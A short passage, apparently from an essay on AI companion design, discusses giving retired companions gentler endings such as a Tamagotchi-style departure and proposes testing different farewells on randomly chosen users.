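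Designers could also give a relationship a better ending. Knox and colleagues point out that a companion has no natural lifespan, and that users might object fiercely to a programmed death. They suggest a gentler model from some Tamagotchis, which grew up, found a partner and left home instead of dying. The next company that retires a companion could easily test whether adults find such a story comforting or insulting, by offering different farewells to randomly chosen users and asking them months later how much they still miss it.
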